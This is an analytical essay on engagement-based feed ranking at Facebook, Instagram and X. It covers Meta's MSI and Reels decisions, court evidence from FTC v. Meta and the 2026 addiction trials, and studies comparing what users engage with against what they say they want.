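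Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. People did spend less time there, but in tests in August 2018, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Time spent and daily users can therefore move in opposite directions on a real platform, as they could in the invented service.

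Facebook had an ethical motive and a business motive for the change, and employees discussed both. In an internal training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." The change was meant to increase a metric of engagement between users, and Facebook accepted some loss of time spent on the platform in return. It is less clear whether the company would have kept the new ranking if the number of daily users had fallen.

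### Publishers and parties adapt

The change did some good. According to one memo, users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, and it was also more trustworthy. But in Hagey and Horwitz's account, the harm from the large rewards for comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. When Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

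That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the most divisive posts were now spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed success, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they had the same weight as 480,000 likes before multipliers. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed, and Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

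Peretti was not a neutral source, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But political parties in several countries told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused the share of its posts that were negative to rise from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to use them, but "you use what works".

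Politicians have a reason to blame software for their own attacks, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate. Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, made a count that seems more objective. The firm found that the percentage of insults and threats on Spanish pages about politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook had changed its ranking, so much of the rise may have had nothing to do with the feed.

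Facebook's data scientists had better evidence about the posts themselves, finding misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new ranking rewarded. No published test compares the tone of comments under the old and new rankings, so the overall effect on conversation is uncertain. The evidence is strongest for news and politics, and it doesn't show that friends became ruder to each other.

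A short test on readers would have missed how the parties responded, because authors have little reason to adapt before a launch. Facebook's researchers reported the parties' complaints in April 2019, more than a year after the launch.

### Points from further down the chain

Facebook's ranking also considered people other than the viewer. A part of the score called "downstream MSI" moved a post up someone's feed if the model expected others to comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. A simplified version is

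score = viewer's own expected points + P(viewer reshares) × expected points further down the chain

Suppose each reshare leads to two significant comments, together worth 60 points, and to an average of r further reshares. The whole chain is then worth 60 + 60r + 60r² + …, which equals 60 / (1 − r) if r is below 1. The last column of the table assumes that the viewer has a 1% chance of resharing the post. All these numbers are invented.

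| Further reshares per reshare, r | Value of the chain | Added to the post's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 6.0 |

The opinion about cyclists scored 1.24 based on the viewer's own reactions. A post that spreads widely can score several times as much because of expected arguments among people the viewer has never met, even if the viewer will probably ignore it.

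In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Facebook's integrity team, which works on the quality and trustworthiness of content, later concentrated on downstream MSI. In early tests on posts about civic matters and health, reducing its influence reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. It was also making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

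The team wanted to extend the change to other subjects and countries. Anna Stepanov, who led this work, presented the idea to Zuckerberg. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

MSI was therefore the deciding metric on record, not time spent or daily users. This made MSI very hard to fix, because an angry comment earned as many points as a friendly one. Any change that prevented angry exchanges would lower MSI unless it produced enough other interactions to make up for them. Zuckerberg's worry about losing engagement was also realistic. When researchers removed reshares from some people's feeds during the 2020 election, those people saw much less from untrustworthy sources but also clicked and reacted less, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research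 Election Study*.

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why the company has an integrity team. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for political polarisation as a whole, but the researchers had made a narrower complaint, that the ranking rewarded anger on Facebook. The company partly accepted this. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

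Facebook changed its feed to reward conversation, as critics of feeds designed to maximise time often suggest. Its chief executive publicly supported the change, and the company was willing to let people spend less time on the site, but its researchers still thought public debate got worse. The ranking system gave interactions points based on who interacted and how, but not on whether they enjoyed it. If starting an argument is the easiest way to get comments, a target for interaction can also lower the quality of that interaction.

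### Posts that users called bad for the world

Facebook also surveyed users on whether particular posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that the most widely seen posts were more likely to be rated "bad for the world", which alarmed some employees.

The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then ranked those posts lower in a test. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company calls these visits sessions, and its executives watch the number closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in an internal summary, adding that this had motivated it to try something else. In a second version, the team demoted more posts, but each one by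 less. This version left more of the objectionable content in people's feeds than the first had, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved it.

Facebook knew of two ways to improve the feed and adopted the less effective one because the more effective one reduced visits. This is the clearest case at the company of a usage metric limiting how much a feed was improved.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that no change to the News Feed was "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the newspaper's sources had no power to make decisions. His statement doesn't contradict the team's summary, which was about sessions rather than time spent. It also doesn't rule out usage as the decisive reason among several.

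A better defence of the decision is that a fall in sessions may be a sign that the stronger version made Facebook less useful. Kohavi and colleagues had recommended judging Bing's experiments by sessions per user. People may also want to see posts that they consider bad for the world, such as a politician's outrageous remark that everyone at work will be discussing. But an early fall doesn't always last, as YouTube found when it demoted "trashy" videos. Roose and colleagues don't report how large the fall in Facebook's sessions was or how long the test ran, so it is impossible to say whether sessions would have recovered with more time.

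Concerns other than lost usage also held back such changes. Employees had built a model to find and demote "hate bait", posts that follow the rules but provoke many hateful comments. Facebook used it in groups but not on pages. Two people familiar with the discussions said the policy team had objected because the model would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed this and said the decision had nothing to do with politics or lost usage. He said the model could unfairly punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that someone could sabotage a page by filling it with toxic replies.

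### Instagram's retreat in 2022

MSI was meant to bring people back to their friends, but within a few years the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, was moving its feeds towards videos from strangers. In July 2022 Zuckerberg said that recommendations made up about 15% of what people saw on Facebook, and more on Instagram. He planned to raise the figure to around 30% by the end of 2023, despite objections (Morris, 2022, *Mark Zuckerberg ignores objections*).

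Instagram was also testing a feed of full-screen photos and videos on a small share of its users. Complaints spread for a week, and Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian, two of the app's biggest stars, shared a meme that read "Make Instagram Instagram again". Three days later, Instagram announced it would end the test and temporarily show fewer recommended posts.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained why in an interview for Platformer's *Instagram walks back its changes*. He said of the full-screen design that "people are frustrated and the usage data isn't great". Because the complaints and the usage data were both unfavourable, this case alone doesn't show which mattered more. But people were also complaining about the growing amount of video, and Instagram did not retreat from it. Mosseri said people kept sharing and interacting with more video. This suggests that complaints alone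 would probably not have been enough to end the full-screen test.

Mosseri gave a different reason for cutting recommendations. He said posts from accounts people don't follow should delight them, and too few did. He wouldn't say how large the cut was, and the published interview gives no metric for it. He expected to increase the number of recommendations again once they improved. According to Gizmodo, Meta's spokesperson mentioned internal findings and user feedback. That same week, Meta was promoting its recommendations with a usage figure. Social Media Today reported that a new model had raised watch time in Facebook's player for Reels, its short videos, by 15%.

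### The evidence in FTC v. Meta

The retreat was temporary. The best figures on what followed come from a lawsuit in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, accused Meta of protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC argued, among other things, that Meta had let its apps get worse by neglecting posts from friends and family. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gives these figures for American users in January 2025.

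| | Facebook | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Change in that share over two years | Down almost a quarter | Down more than a third |
| Friends' original posts as a share of the main feed | Under 15% | 5% |

Over the same two years, the share of time spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. All of these videos come from accounts the viewer has not friended or followed.

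The share of time people spend on friends' posts can fall even when the time itself doesn't. If someone spends 10 of their 50 daily minutes on friends' posts and then adds 24 minutes of Reels to those 50, the share falls from 20% to about 14%. People had also moved much of their contact with friends out of the feed. Mosseri said in 2022 that Instagram users shared more photos and videos each day in private messages than in Stories, and more in Stories than in the feed.

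Boasberg gave six causes for the change. Smartphones made group chats easy, and faster mobile data made video watchable anywhere. Better AI could find a stranger's video that someone would like more than a dull update from a friend. Many users' friend lists had filled up with people they no longer knew. TikTok then built an app around recommended videos. People also lost interest in posting publicly, which left Meta with fewer friends' posts to show.

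As TikTok became popular with young American adults, they cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. Meta estimated in 2021 that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok were using Facebook 17–26% less because of it. Meta responded by adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021 to keep people on its own apps. The metric behind the launch was fairly clearly time spent, which Meta wanted to win back even though Reels carried fewer advertisements and reduced its revenue in the short term.

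Meta later measured the effect of Reels by withholding it from a group of Instagram users. People with Reels spent 48% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Mosseri testified that he could think of nothing else that had increased time spent by close to that much. By comparison, removing all ads from Facebook raised time spent by only 7%. If openings rose by about 10%, the average Instagram visit became about a third longer (1.48 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.35), so most of the extra time came from longer visits. Because Reels increased both total time and the number of visits, Meta didn't have to choose between them.

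In another experiment, Facebook showed some people 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Time spent hardly changed in either group. Boasberg took this as evidence against surveys in which users said they wanted more posts from friends, though it is equally poor evidence that they wanted fewer.

The experiment also made only a small change. If friends' original posts make up 15% of a feed, a 20% increase adds three posts in every hundred. The reported result covers only time spent, so people might have replied to friends more, or liked the app better, without staying longer. If time spent really was the same either way, Meta could have shown slightly more posts from friends without reducing it, at least to users whose friends had posted enough.

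### Did users choose the videos?

There is a good case that people were moving to video anyway. Mosseri said the shift began long before Instagram started to favour recommendations, and that Instagram caused only a minority of it. He gave the example of India, where the mobile network Jio offered free data and forced its rivals to cut their prices. People then spent far more time online, and their time on video grew fastest. He said the same thing happened repeatedly in other countries when data became cheaper and faster.

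The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, tested what people treat as alternatives to its apps. He paid some of 6,000 volunteers $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they cut their time there by about two-thirds. For each other app, List divided its share of the freed time by its previous share of people's time. A ratio above 1 means that people turned to the app more than their earlier habits would predict. For people giving up Instagram, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. People seem to use Instagram for much the same purposes as the video apps. But Instagram was already mostly video by the time of the experiment, so the results can't show what people would have preferred before Meta changed it.

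Boasberg also reasoned that Meta has no motive to hide posts that would bring people in, because it wants them to spend as much time as possible on its apps. He found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the apps of ten years ago. He may well be right, but a company that maximises time spent on its apps can still show people things they later regret watching. He was also deciding whether Meta had a monopoly, not whether people had better conversations on its apps.

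Meta's defence is weakest on the supply of friends' posts. Instagram's analysts concluded that ranking probably wasn't why the share of friends' content was shrinking, and that the app was running out of such posts to show. This explains why Instagram didn't show more of them, but not why friends had stopped posting. Ranking may have contributed by pushing friends' posts below strangers' videos, so that they got less feedback. LinkedIn's experiment suggests that authors who get less feedback are less active. A Facebook employee had warned about ranking and personal sharing in 2018.

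Ranking can't be the whole explanation, because Facebook users were posting less about themselves well before Reels existed, and group chats were an attractive alternative anyway. How much ranking contributed is unknown, and neither of Meta's experiments could have measured it, since both compared viewers. In the Instagram experiment, the people without Reels had friends with Reels, who may have been posting less as a result. Instagram was probably duller for the people without Reels than it would have been if nobody had Reels, so the 48% may exaggerate how much people preferred the new Instagram to the old one. If nobody had Reels, though, many of their friends might have left for TikTok.

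### Goals for time, on trial

Boasberg wrote that Meta's goal was to maximise time spent, but Zuckerberg has testified that the company no longer sets such goals. In February 2026 he appeared before a Los Angeles jury in a case brought by Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, produced emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages, according to *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial*. Zuckerberg answered that Meta had since changed its approach.

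Lanier also showed the jury internal messages and presentations, including one in which an insider described the algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way", as quoted in California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes a 2020 document showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. A company that wants more daily users in ten years has an obvious interest in children who keep returning, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Lanier also presented goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram. Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old.

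The emails from 2014 and 2015 fit Zuckerberg's account because they predate the MSI change, when he publicly accepted a fall in time spent. A more recent exhibit is harder to reconcile with it. *Court Docs Show Instagram Tracked Rising Use, Prioritized Teens*, from Particle.news, reports that executives tracked "milestones" for average daily use, which rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. If the milestones were targets, Meta still had goals for time spent, but they may have been only forecasts or records of actual use.

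A metric can still influence decisions after a company stops using it as a goal. In the "bad for the world" test, the team was trying to improve the content of the feed, but it tried something weaker because sessions fell. A team with no target for time can also abandon a change because it reduces the time people spend. The testimony about goals therefore shows less than either side suggested.

The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded Kaley and her mother $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal, according to ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026). In August 2026 Meta was back in court in Oakland, California, where several states accused it of designing its apps to addict children. Meta called the claims unsubstantiated, and Mosseri denied hiding information about Instagram's safety. Later that month, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement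 with 48 states, which included new protections for teenagers. These cases were about harm to young people, and although they produced useful evidence about what Meta tracked, nobody asked the jurors whether conversation between users had improved or worsened.

Meta's usage was still rising in the third quarter of 2026, when an average of 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of its apps, 3% more than a year earlier (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Revenue grew by 26%, so revenue per daily user rose by about 22%. More than two-fifths of the world's population already uses Meta's apps every day, so the company can't add users at anything close to 26% a year, and it has good reason to care how long each person stays.

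*Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that time per Instagram user reached a record in the same quarter. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said that changes to the ranking of Reels had raised the time people spent watching them by over 4%. One change was to rank whole sequences of videos instead of judging each one separately, and another was to give the model more detailed information about what people watch. Li chose to give investors this result, though she didn't say that Meta had used watch time to decide whether to launch the changes.

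## Do users want the posts that engagement ranking shows them?

People with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram than people without. Economists would call this a revealed preference for Reels, meaning one inferred from what people do, as opposed to a stated preference, which is what people say they want. Engagement-based ranking relies mainly on revealed preferences, partly because platforms record far more clicks and pauses than survey answers.

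Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips to illustrate how engagement ranking can go wrong. A party guest has eaten nearly all the chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without worrying. In the paper's model, the platform, like the host, wants only to make its users happy. It can still fail, because it sees how much people consume but not what they get out of it.

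### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In the model, a user sees posts one at a time and has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each post while it is interested, and after each post it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to it. Viewing each post also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. The impulsive self ignores all this and, after each post, moves straight on to the next with probability p. The user can leave only when the impulsive self doesn't move on.

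A session can therefore have two parts. In the first, the user sees one post, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on until the reflective self wants to stop. The impulsive self may then keep scrolling for a while.

posts the user wanted = 1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

posts the user didn't want = p + p² + … = p / (1 − p)

Each wanted post is worth v − W on balance, and each unwanted one costs W, so

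session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if the net benefit is positive.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five posts and gains 1 from each. The platform then raises p by finding posts that are harder to put down but no more valuable.

| p | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Session length | Net benefit |
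| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | – | – | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

At p = 0.85 a visit would bring 5.7 unwanted posts and a net loss, so the user stops visiting. The longest session the user will accept is ten posts, at p = 0.833, and its net benefit is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest acceptable session always has zero net benefit when only p changes. Engagement therefore rises with each increase in p until the user stops visiting, when it drops to zero. In the clickbait model of Immorlica and colleagues, competition between authors also eliminated the reader's entire benefit.

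Suppose the platform finds better posts instead. The impulsive self plays no part (p = 0), and q rises from 0.8 to 0.875 because the posts hold the user's interest for longer. The session is again eight posts long, so someone who looks only at session length can't distinguish it from the eight-post session in the table. But the user wanted all eight posts and gains 8 from them, compared with 2 from the session in the table.

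Real changes probably mix the two, because a post that is hard to put down is often also more enjoyable. If v rises from 2 by the same amount as p, the net benefit rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when p is 0.55 and sessions last 6.2 posts. It then falls, reaching zero when sessions last 14.5 posts. A company that maximises engagement therefore helps its users up to the peak and harms them after it, but it can't detect the change from session length alone.

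Engagement can be a misleading measure of what users want even when they aren't acting on impulse. Someone who needs to fix a tap might learn how from one short video, or more slowly from a series of ten. The series produces more engagement but less benefit per minute.

### What a count of users adds

A platform that also counts its users can detect some of this. Suppose that W is spread evenly between 0 and 2 across people, because some have better things to do than others. Each person visits only if visiting is worth more to them than what they would otherwise do.

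| | Visitors per 100 people | Posts per visitor | Total posts seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original feed (p = 0, q = 0.8) | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Harder to put down (p = 0.75, q = 0.8) | 62.5 | 8 | 500 |
| Better posts (p = 0, q = 0.875) | 100 | 8 | 800 |

Both changes raise the average per visitor by 60%, but the first drives away more than a third of the visitors. This is a point in favour of daily active users as a metric. Even if critics are right about the marginal user's influence, a company that tracked only minutes per active user might do worse.

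But the count reflects harm only when someone stops visiting. A person with W = 1 gets 5 from the original feed and 2 from the one that is harder to put down, and visits either way. The model also assumes that people know what a visit will be worth to them. They may need months to notice how much of their evenings they are losing, and a two-week test would record only the longer sessions.

By this standard, Reels look better than their critics might expect. People who had them also opened Instagram more often and were less likely to stop using it, which is not what the model predicts for videos that are merely hard to stop watching. But people don't always open an app after reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people can come across a platform's videos embedded elsewhere without choosing to visit it, and a notification or a habit can presumably have a similar effect.

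Elon Musk has made a similar distinction about X. In January 2025 he said that negative posts increased the time users spent there "but not unregretted user time", according to Social Media Today. X can log time spent automatically, but to measure unregretted time it would have to ask users or find signs of regret in their behaviour. For example, it could insert a reminder to take a break. Users who are still interested will scroll past it, but those who are merely hooked get a chance to leave, so many departures would suggest a high p.

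Paying for news may also show what people value, because few people take out a $35-a-month subscription on impulse. Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, followed the registered readers of a major European newspaper's website for 40 weeks in the late 2010s. They separated the effect of articles from readers' existing tastes by using weekly changes in what the editors published, and an election that mattered more to readers in one country than to those in a neighbouring country with the same language. More polarising articles led people to spend longer on the site but did not make them more likely to subscribe. During the election, reading such articles made people less likely to subscribe and more likely to cancel.

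Yan and Miller estimate that one extra click on an article with us-versus-them language lowered the weekly chance of subscribing by 1.6 percentage points. The size of this effect is hard to take literally, because the average chance was only 0.63% and can't fall below zero, but the direction is easier to believe. Editors chose nearly everything on the site, so the study is evidence about polarising news, not ranked feeds.

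### Readers rate their own feeds

The most direct way to find out whether people want the posts in a ranked feed is to ask them about each one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

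The table gives the difference between ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the typical ranked tweet was angrier than 68% of chronological ones.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

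Twitter users in 2023 slightly preferred the tweets that engagement ranking showed them overall, but they did not prefer the political ones. Ranked political tweets were also more hostile to the other side (0.24) and made readers feel worse about the people on that side (−0.17). The ranked feed made users a little happier (0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, since a company wants its users to return.

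The small overall preference for ranked tweets is the more surprising result. The ranking system had learned from each person's past behaviour, yet people only slightly preferred its selection to the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Twitter's internal tests had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the site. Many of the ranked tweets came from strangers, and finding strangers' tweets that people want about as much as those from accounts they chose is arguably an achievement. It might matter a great deal to someone who follows few accounts. But participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and use Twitter at least a few times a week, so the study didn't measure the effect on occasional users, who may benefit most from recommendations.

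Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by what people said they wanted, keeping the ten best-rated of the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. Nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so people apparently objected to political hostility mostly when it was aimed at their own side. The feed also contained fewer tweets of any kind from the other side.

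The researchers had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform could choose from thousands, and might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. Many tweets also tied in the ratings, because people could only answer yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke those ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming narrower.

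The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and participants rated twenty tweets in a row, which is different from how people normally read Twitter. The comparison may also understate the effect of ranking, because the ranked feed had already influenced the chronological tweets. People had been writing tweets for the ranked feed for years, and users had found some of the accounts they followed through it.

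A separate audit from the same winter also found more hostility in people's feeds, using a different measure. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* recorded what 463 mostly French volunteers saw on their computers and compared it with everything posted by many of the accounts they followed. Software classed about 2.2% of those accounts' tweets as toxic, meaning that they contained insults, threats or obscenities. Among the tweets from these accounts that appeared in the volunteers' feeds, the share was 49% higher, at about 3.3%. That is roughly one tweet in 30, rather than one in 45.

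The same ranking also changed feeds in ways that many users would probably welcome. It roughly doubled the share of tweets from accounts with fewer than about 600 followers, multiplied the share from people who rarely tweet by 2.6, and doubled the share from accounts in the user's own small community, defined by who follows whom. In a chronological feed, tweets from a friend who tweets once a week tend to be hard to find among those from accounts that tweet ten times a day, and Twitter's ranking partly corrected this.

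In the audit, tweets with the highest rates of replies per view appeared in feeds 97% less often than expected from how many of them there were, which seems to contradict the usual story about replies. The auditors suggest that Twitter moved on from popular tweets to keep the feed fresh. The low exposure may instead have caused the high reply rate. If the ranking shows a tweet to very few people, most of them may be close friends or people already in the conversation, who are the most likely to reply.

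### What people value and what they reply to

Epstein and colleagues audited X by asking users about their values instead of about particular posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users stated how important each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, and the protection of nature, was to them. An AI model then labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. The researchers worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed, and correlated the results with each person's own ranking of the values. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

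| Compared with people's own values | Overall | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | similar | similar |
| Posts X amplifies | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they repost | – | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they like | – | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reply to | – | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People's values are moderately related to those of the accounts they follow and the posts they like and repost, but almost unrelated to their replies. X tended to amplify posts about security, tradition and following rules, and to show fewer about caring and the natural world. A second study by the same team found a similar gap between the parties, though the correlation between Republicans' values and those in amplified posts was slightly positive (0.04).

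In the table, likes and reposts, which make up more than nine-tenths of the recorded engagement, matched people's values fairly well. This doesn't support the account in Stanford HAI's article *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which says the study found that users engage more with content they disagree with. Stanford HAI helped to fund the study.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. Democrats may reply to posts they object to, and because X gives predicted replies a large weight, the feed then shows them more such posts, which provokes more replies. The researchers note that nobody has tested this causal explanation. The engagement data are also sparse. Of 1,023 people whose browsing the extension recorded for a day, only 149 liked, reposted or replied to any post that the model had labelled, and they did so 961 times. If 6.8% of those actions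 were replies, the figures for the two parties are based on about 65 replies in total.

The study pooled everybody's posts to estimate how much X amplifies each value, then compared that single set of estimates with each person's values. The negative correlation therefore means that X amplified values that most participants ranked low, not that it had learned what each person cares about and shown them the opposite. The gap between the parties could arise just because Democrats and Republicans rank the values differently, even if X treated both the same way.

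Values are also an indirect guide to what someone wants to read. A person who puts caring far above security may still want to know about a burglary in their street. Milli and colleagues' simple question about each tweet is better evidence of whether users want the posts they get. Both datasets predate the ranking system that X introduced in January 2026.

Experiments support the first half of the proposed explanation, that people respond to posts they object to. Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz call this tendency the "confrontation effect". They showed political posts on Facebook, including posts for and against Donald Trump, to more than 500,000 Americans, according to Tulane University's *Rage clicks*. People commented and reacted far more often when they disagreed with a post than when they agreed. According to a summary by OBHDP (2024), the journal that published the research, outrage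 drove the effect across six studies, and the effect was stronger when a post seemed threatening or its subject seemed important.

People reply both to posts they want to see more of and to posts they feel somebody has to answer, and the server logs the same event in either case. Likes are less ambiguous, because people rarely like a post in order to object to it. Shares are ambiguous in the same way as replies. Musk said in September 2024 that X treats forwarding a post to friends as a strong sign of liking it, and that if the real reason was outrage, "we are currently not smart enough to realise that" (NDTV, *Elon Musk Reveals How X Algorithm Works*). Nikita Bier later confirmed that X had been set to favour replies, according to Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. By August 2026, the published weight for a reply was well below its 2023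 level.

People who object to a post may still be glad they saw it. Some enjoy an argument, and others want to know what their opponents are saying so that they can answer. Suppose a cyclist replies to the provocative opinion in the earlier example. The ranking has served them well if they like defending cycling, but not if replying leaves them annoyed. The model would need another signal to distinguish these cases, such as whether the cyclist presses "not interested" afterwards.

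### Twenty young adults build a better feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this gap in people aged 18 to 24. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts about news, politics and science and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they would like similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave clearly more coins to reliable sources, but in the first task they had not engaged with reliable sources any more than with unreliable ones.

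The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers deliberately interviewed only people who had one. They excluded only four people for lacking it, but this is weak evidence that nearly everyone has it, because the threshold was low. A person counted as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post and gave that type of post one coin or none. With ten coins for eight posts, someone who valued all the posts about equally would give most of them one coin each.

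The interviews are more informative. Each of the 20 participants chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and built a news feed for that person from 15 posts. They then compared it with the same posts ranked by how much engagement each had received on Facebook. Their own feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and overlapped with the engagement ranking less than a random selection would have. Most participants preferred the feeds they had built, and one called the engagement ranking a "war zone".

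Their feeds contained about as balanced a mix of political views as the engagement ranking did. This seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that ranking by stated preferences narrows the range of views, but the tasks were very different. Milli's participants rated tweets for their own feeds, while these participants chose for somebody else and explained their choices aloud to a researcher. People may sincerely believe that a young voter should hear both sides and still not want to hear the other side themselves.

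Participants also moved a post up when it was labelled as liked or shared by one of the fictional user's friends. Four of the 20 built something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, one of them reasoning that a company wants people to stay on its site. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. People who can say what they want from a feed may therefore not be able to pick out the posts that provide it.

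### Should platforms believe what users say?

Many people who build these products doubt that users' feedback shows what they want. Kufluk, who ran experiments on Twitter's website, writes that he deeply distrusts surveys and interviews. He thinks users can't judge a new feature honestly until they get over their dislike of change, and that they don't understand the problems behind their complaints. Volunteers mislead in the other direction, because they like changes more than other users do. When Twitter introduced a new version of its website, the first people to get it were thrilled, most people accepted it, and the last resented it and wanted to keep the old one. Twitter also tested changes in an app called twttr, whose users had chosen to take part, but ordinary users disliked the changes and the company shut the app down.

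These are good reasons not to let volunteers or angry regulars decide on a redesign, and they apply to some of the complaints about X's feed in 2026. They are weaker objections to the kind of question Milli and colleagues asked. Readers can say whether they want more tweets like the one in front of them without predicting their reaction to an unfamiliar design or knowing how to fix anything. A company can also ask a random sample of users, and ask again once they have got used to a change.

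Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, because people lose nothing by telling a researcher that they prefer science to gossip. Some of the preference for reliable news among Kim and colleagues' participants may come from wanting to look good, even though the researchers tried to reduce this by having them choose for a fictional person. But that motive doesn't easily explain why Milli's participants liked the tweets chosen by ranking slightly more overall and liked the political ones less. It explains even less well why they were content to keep tweets attacking their opponents.

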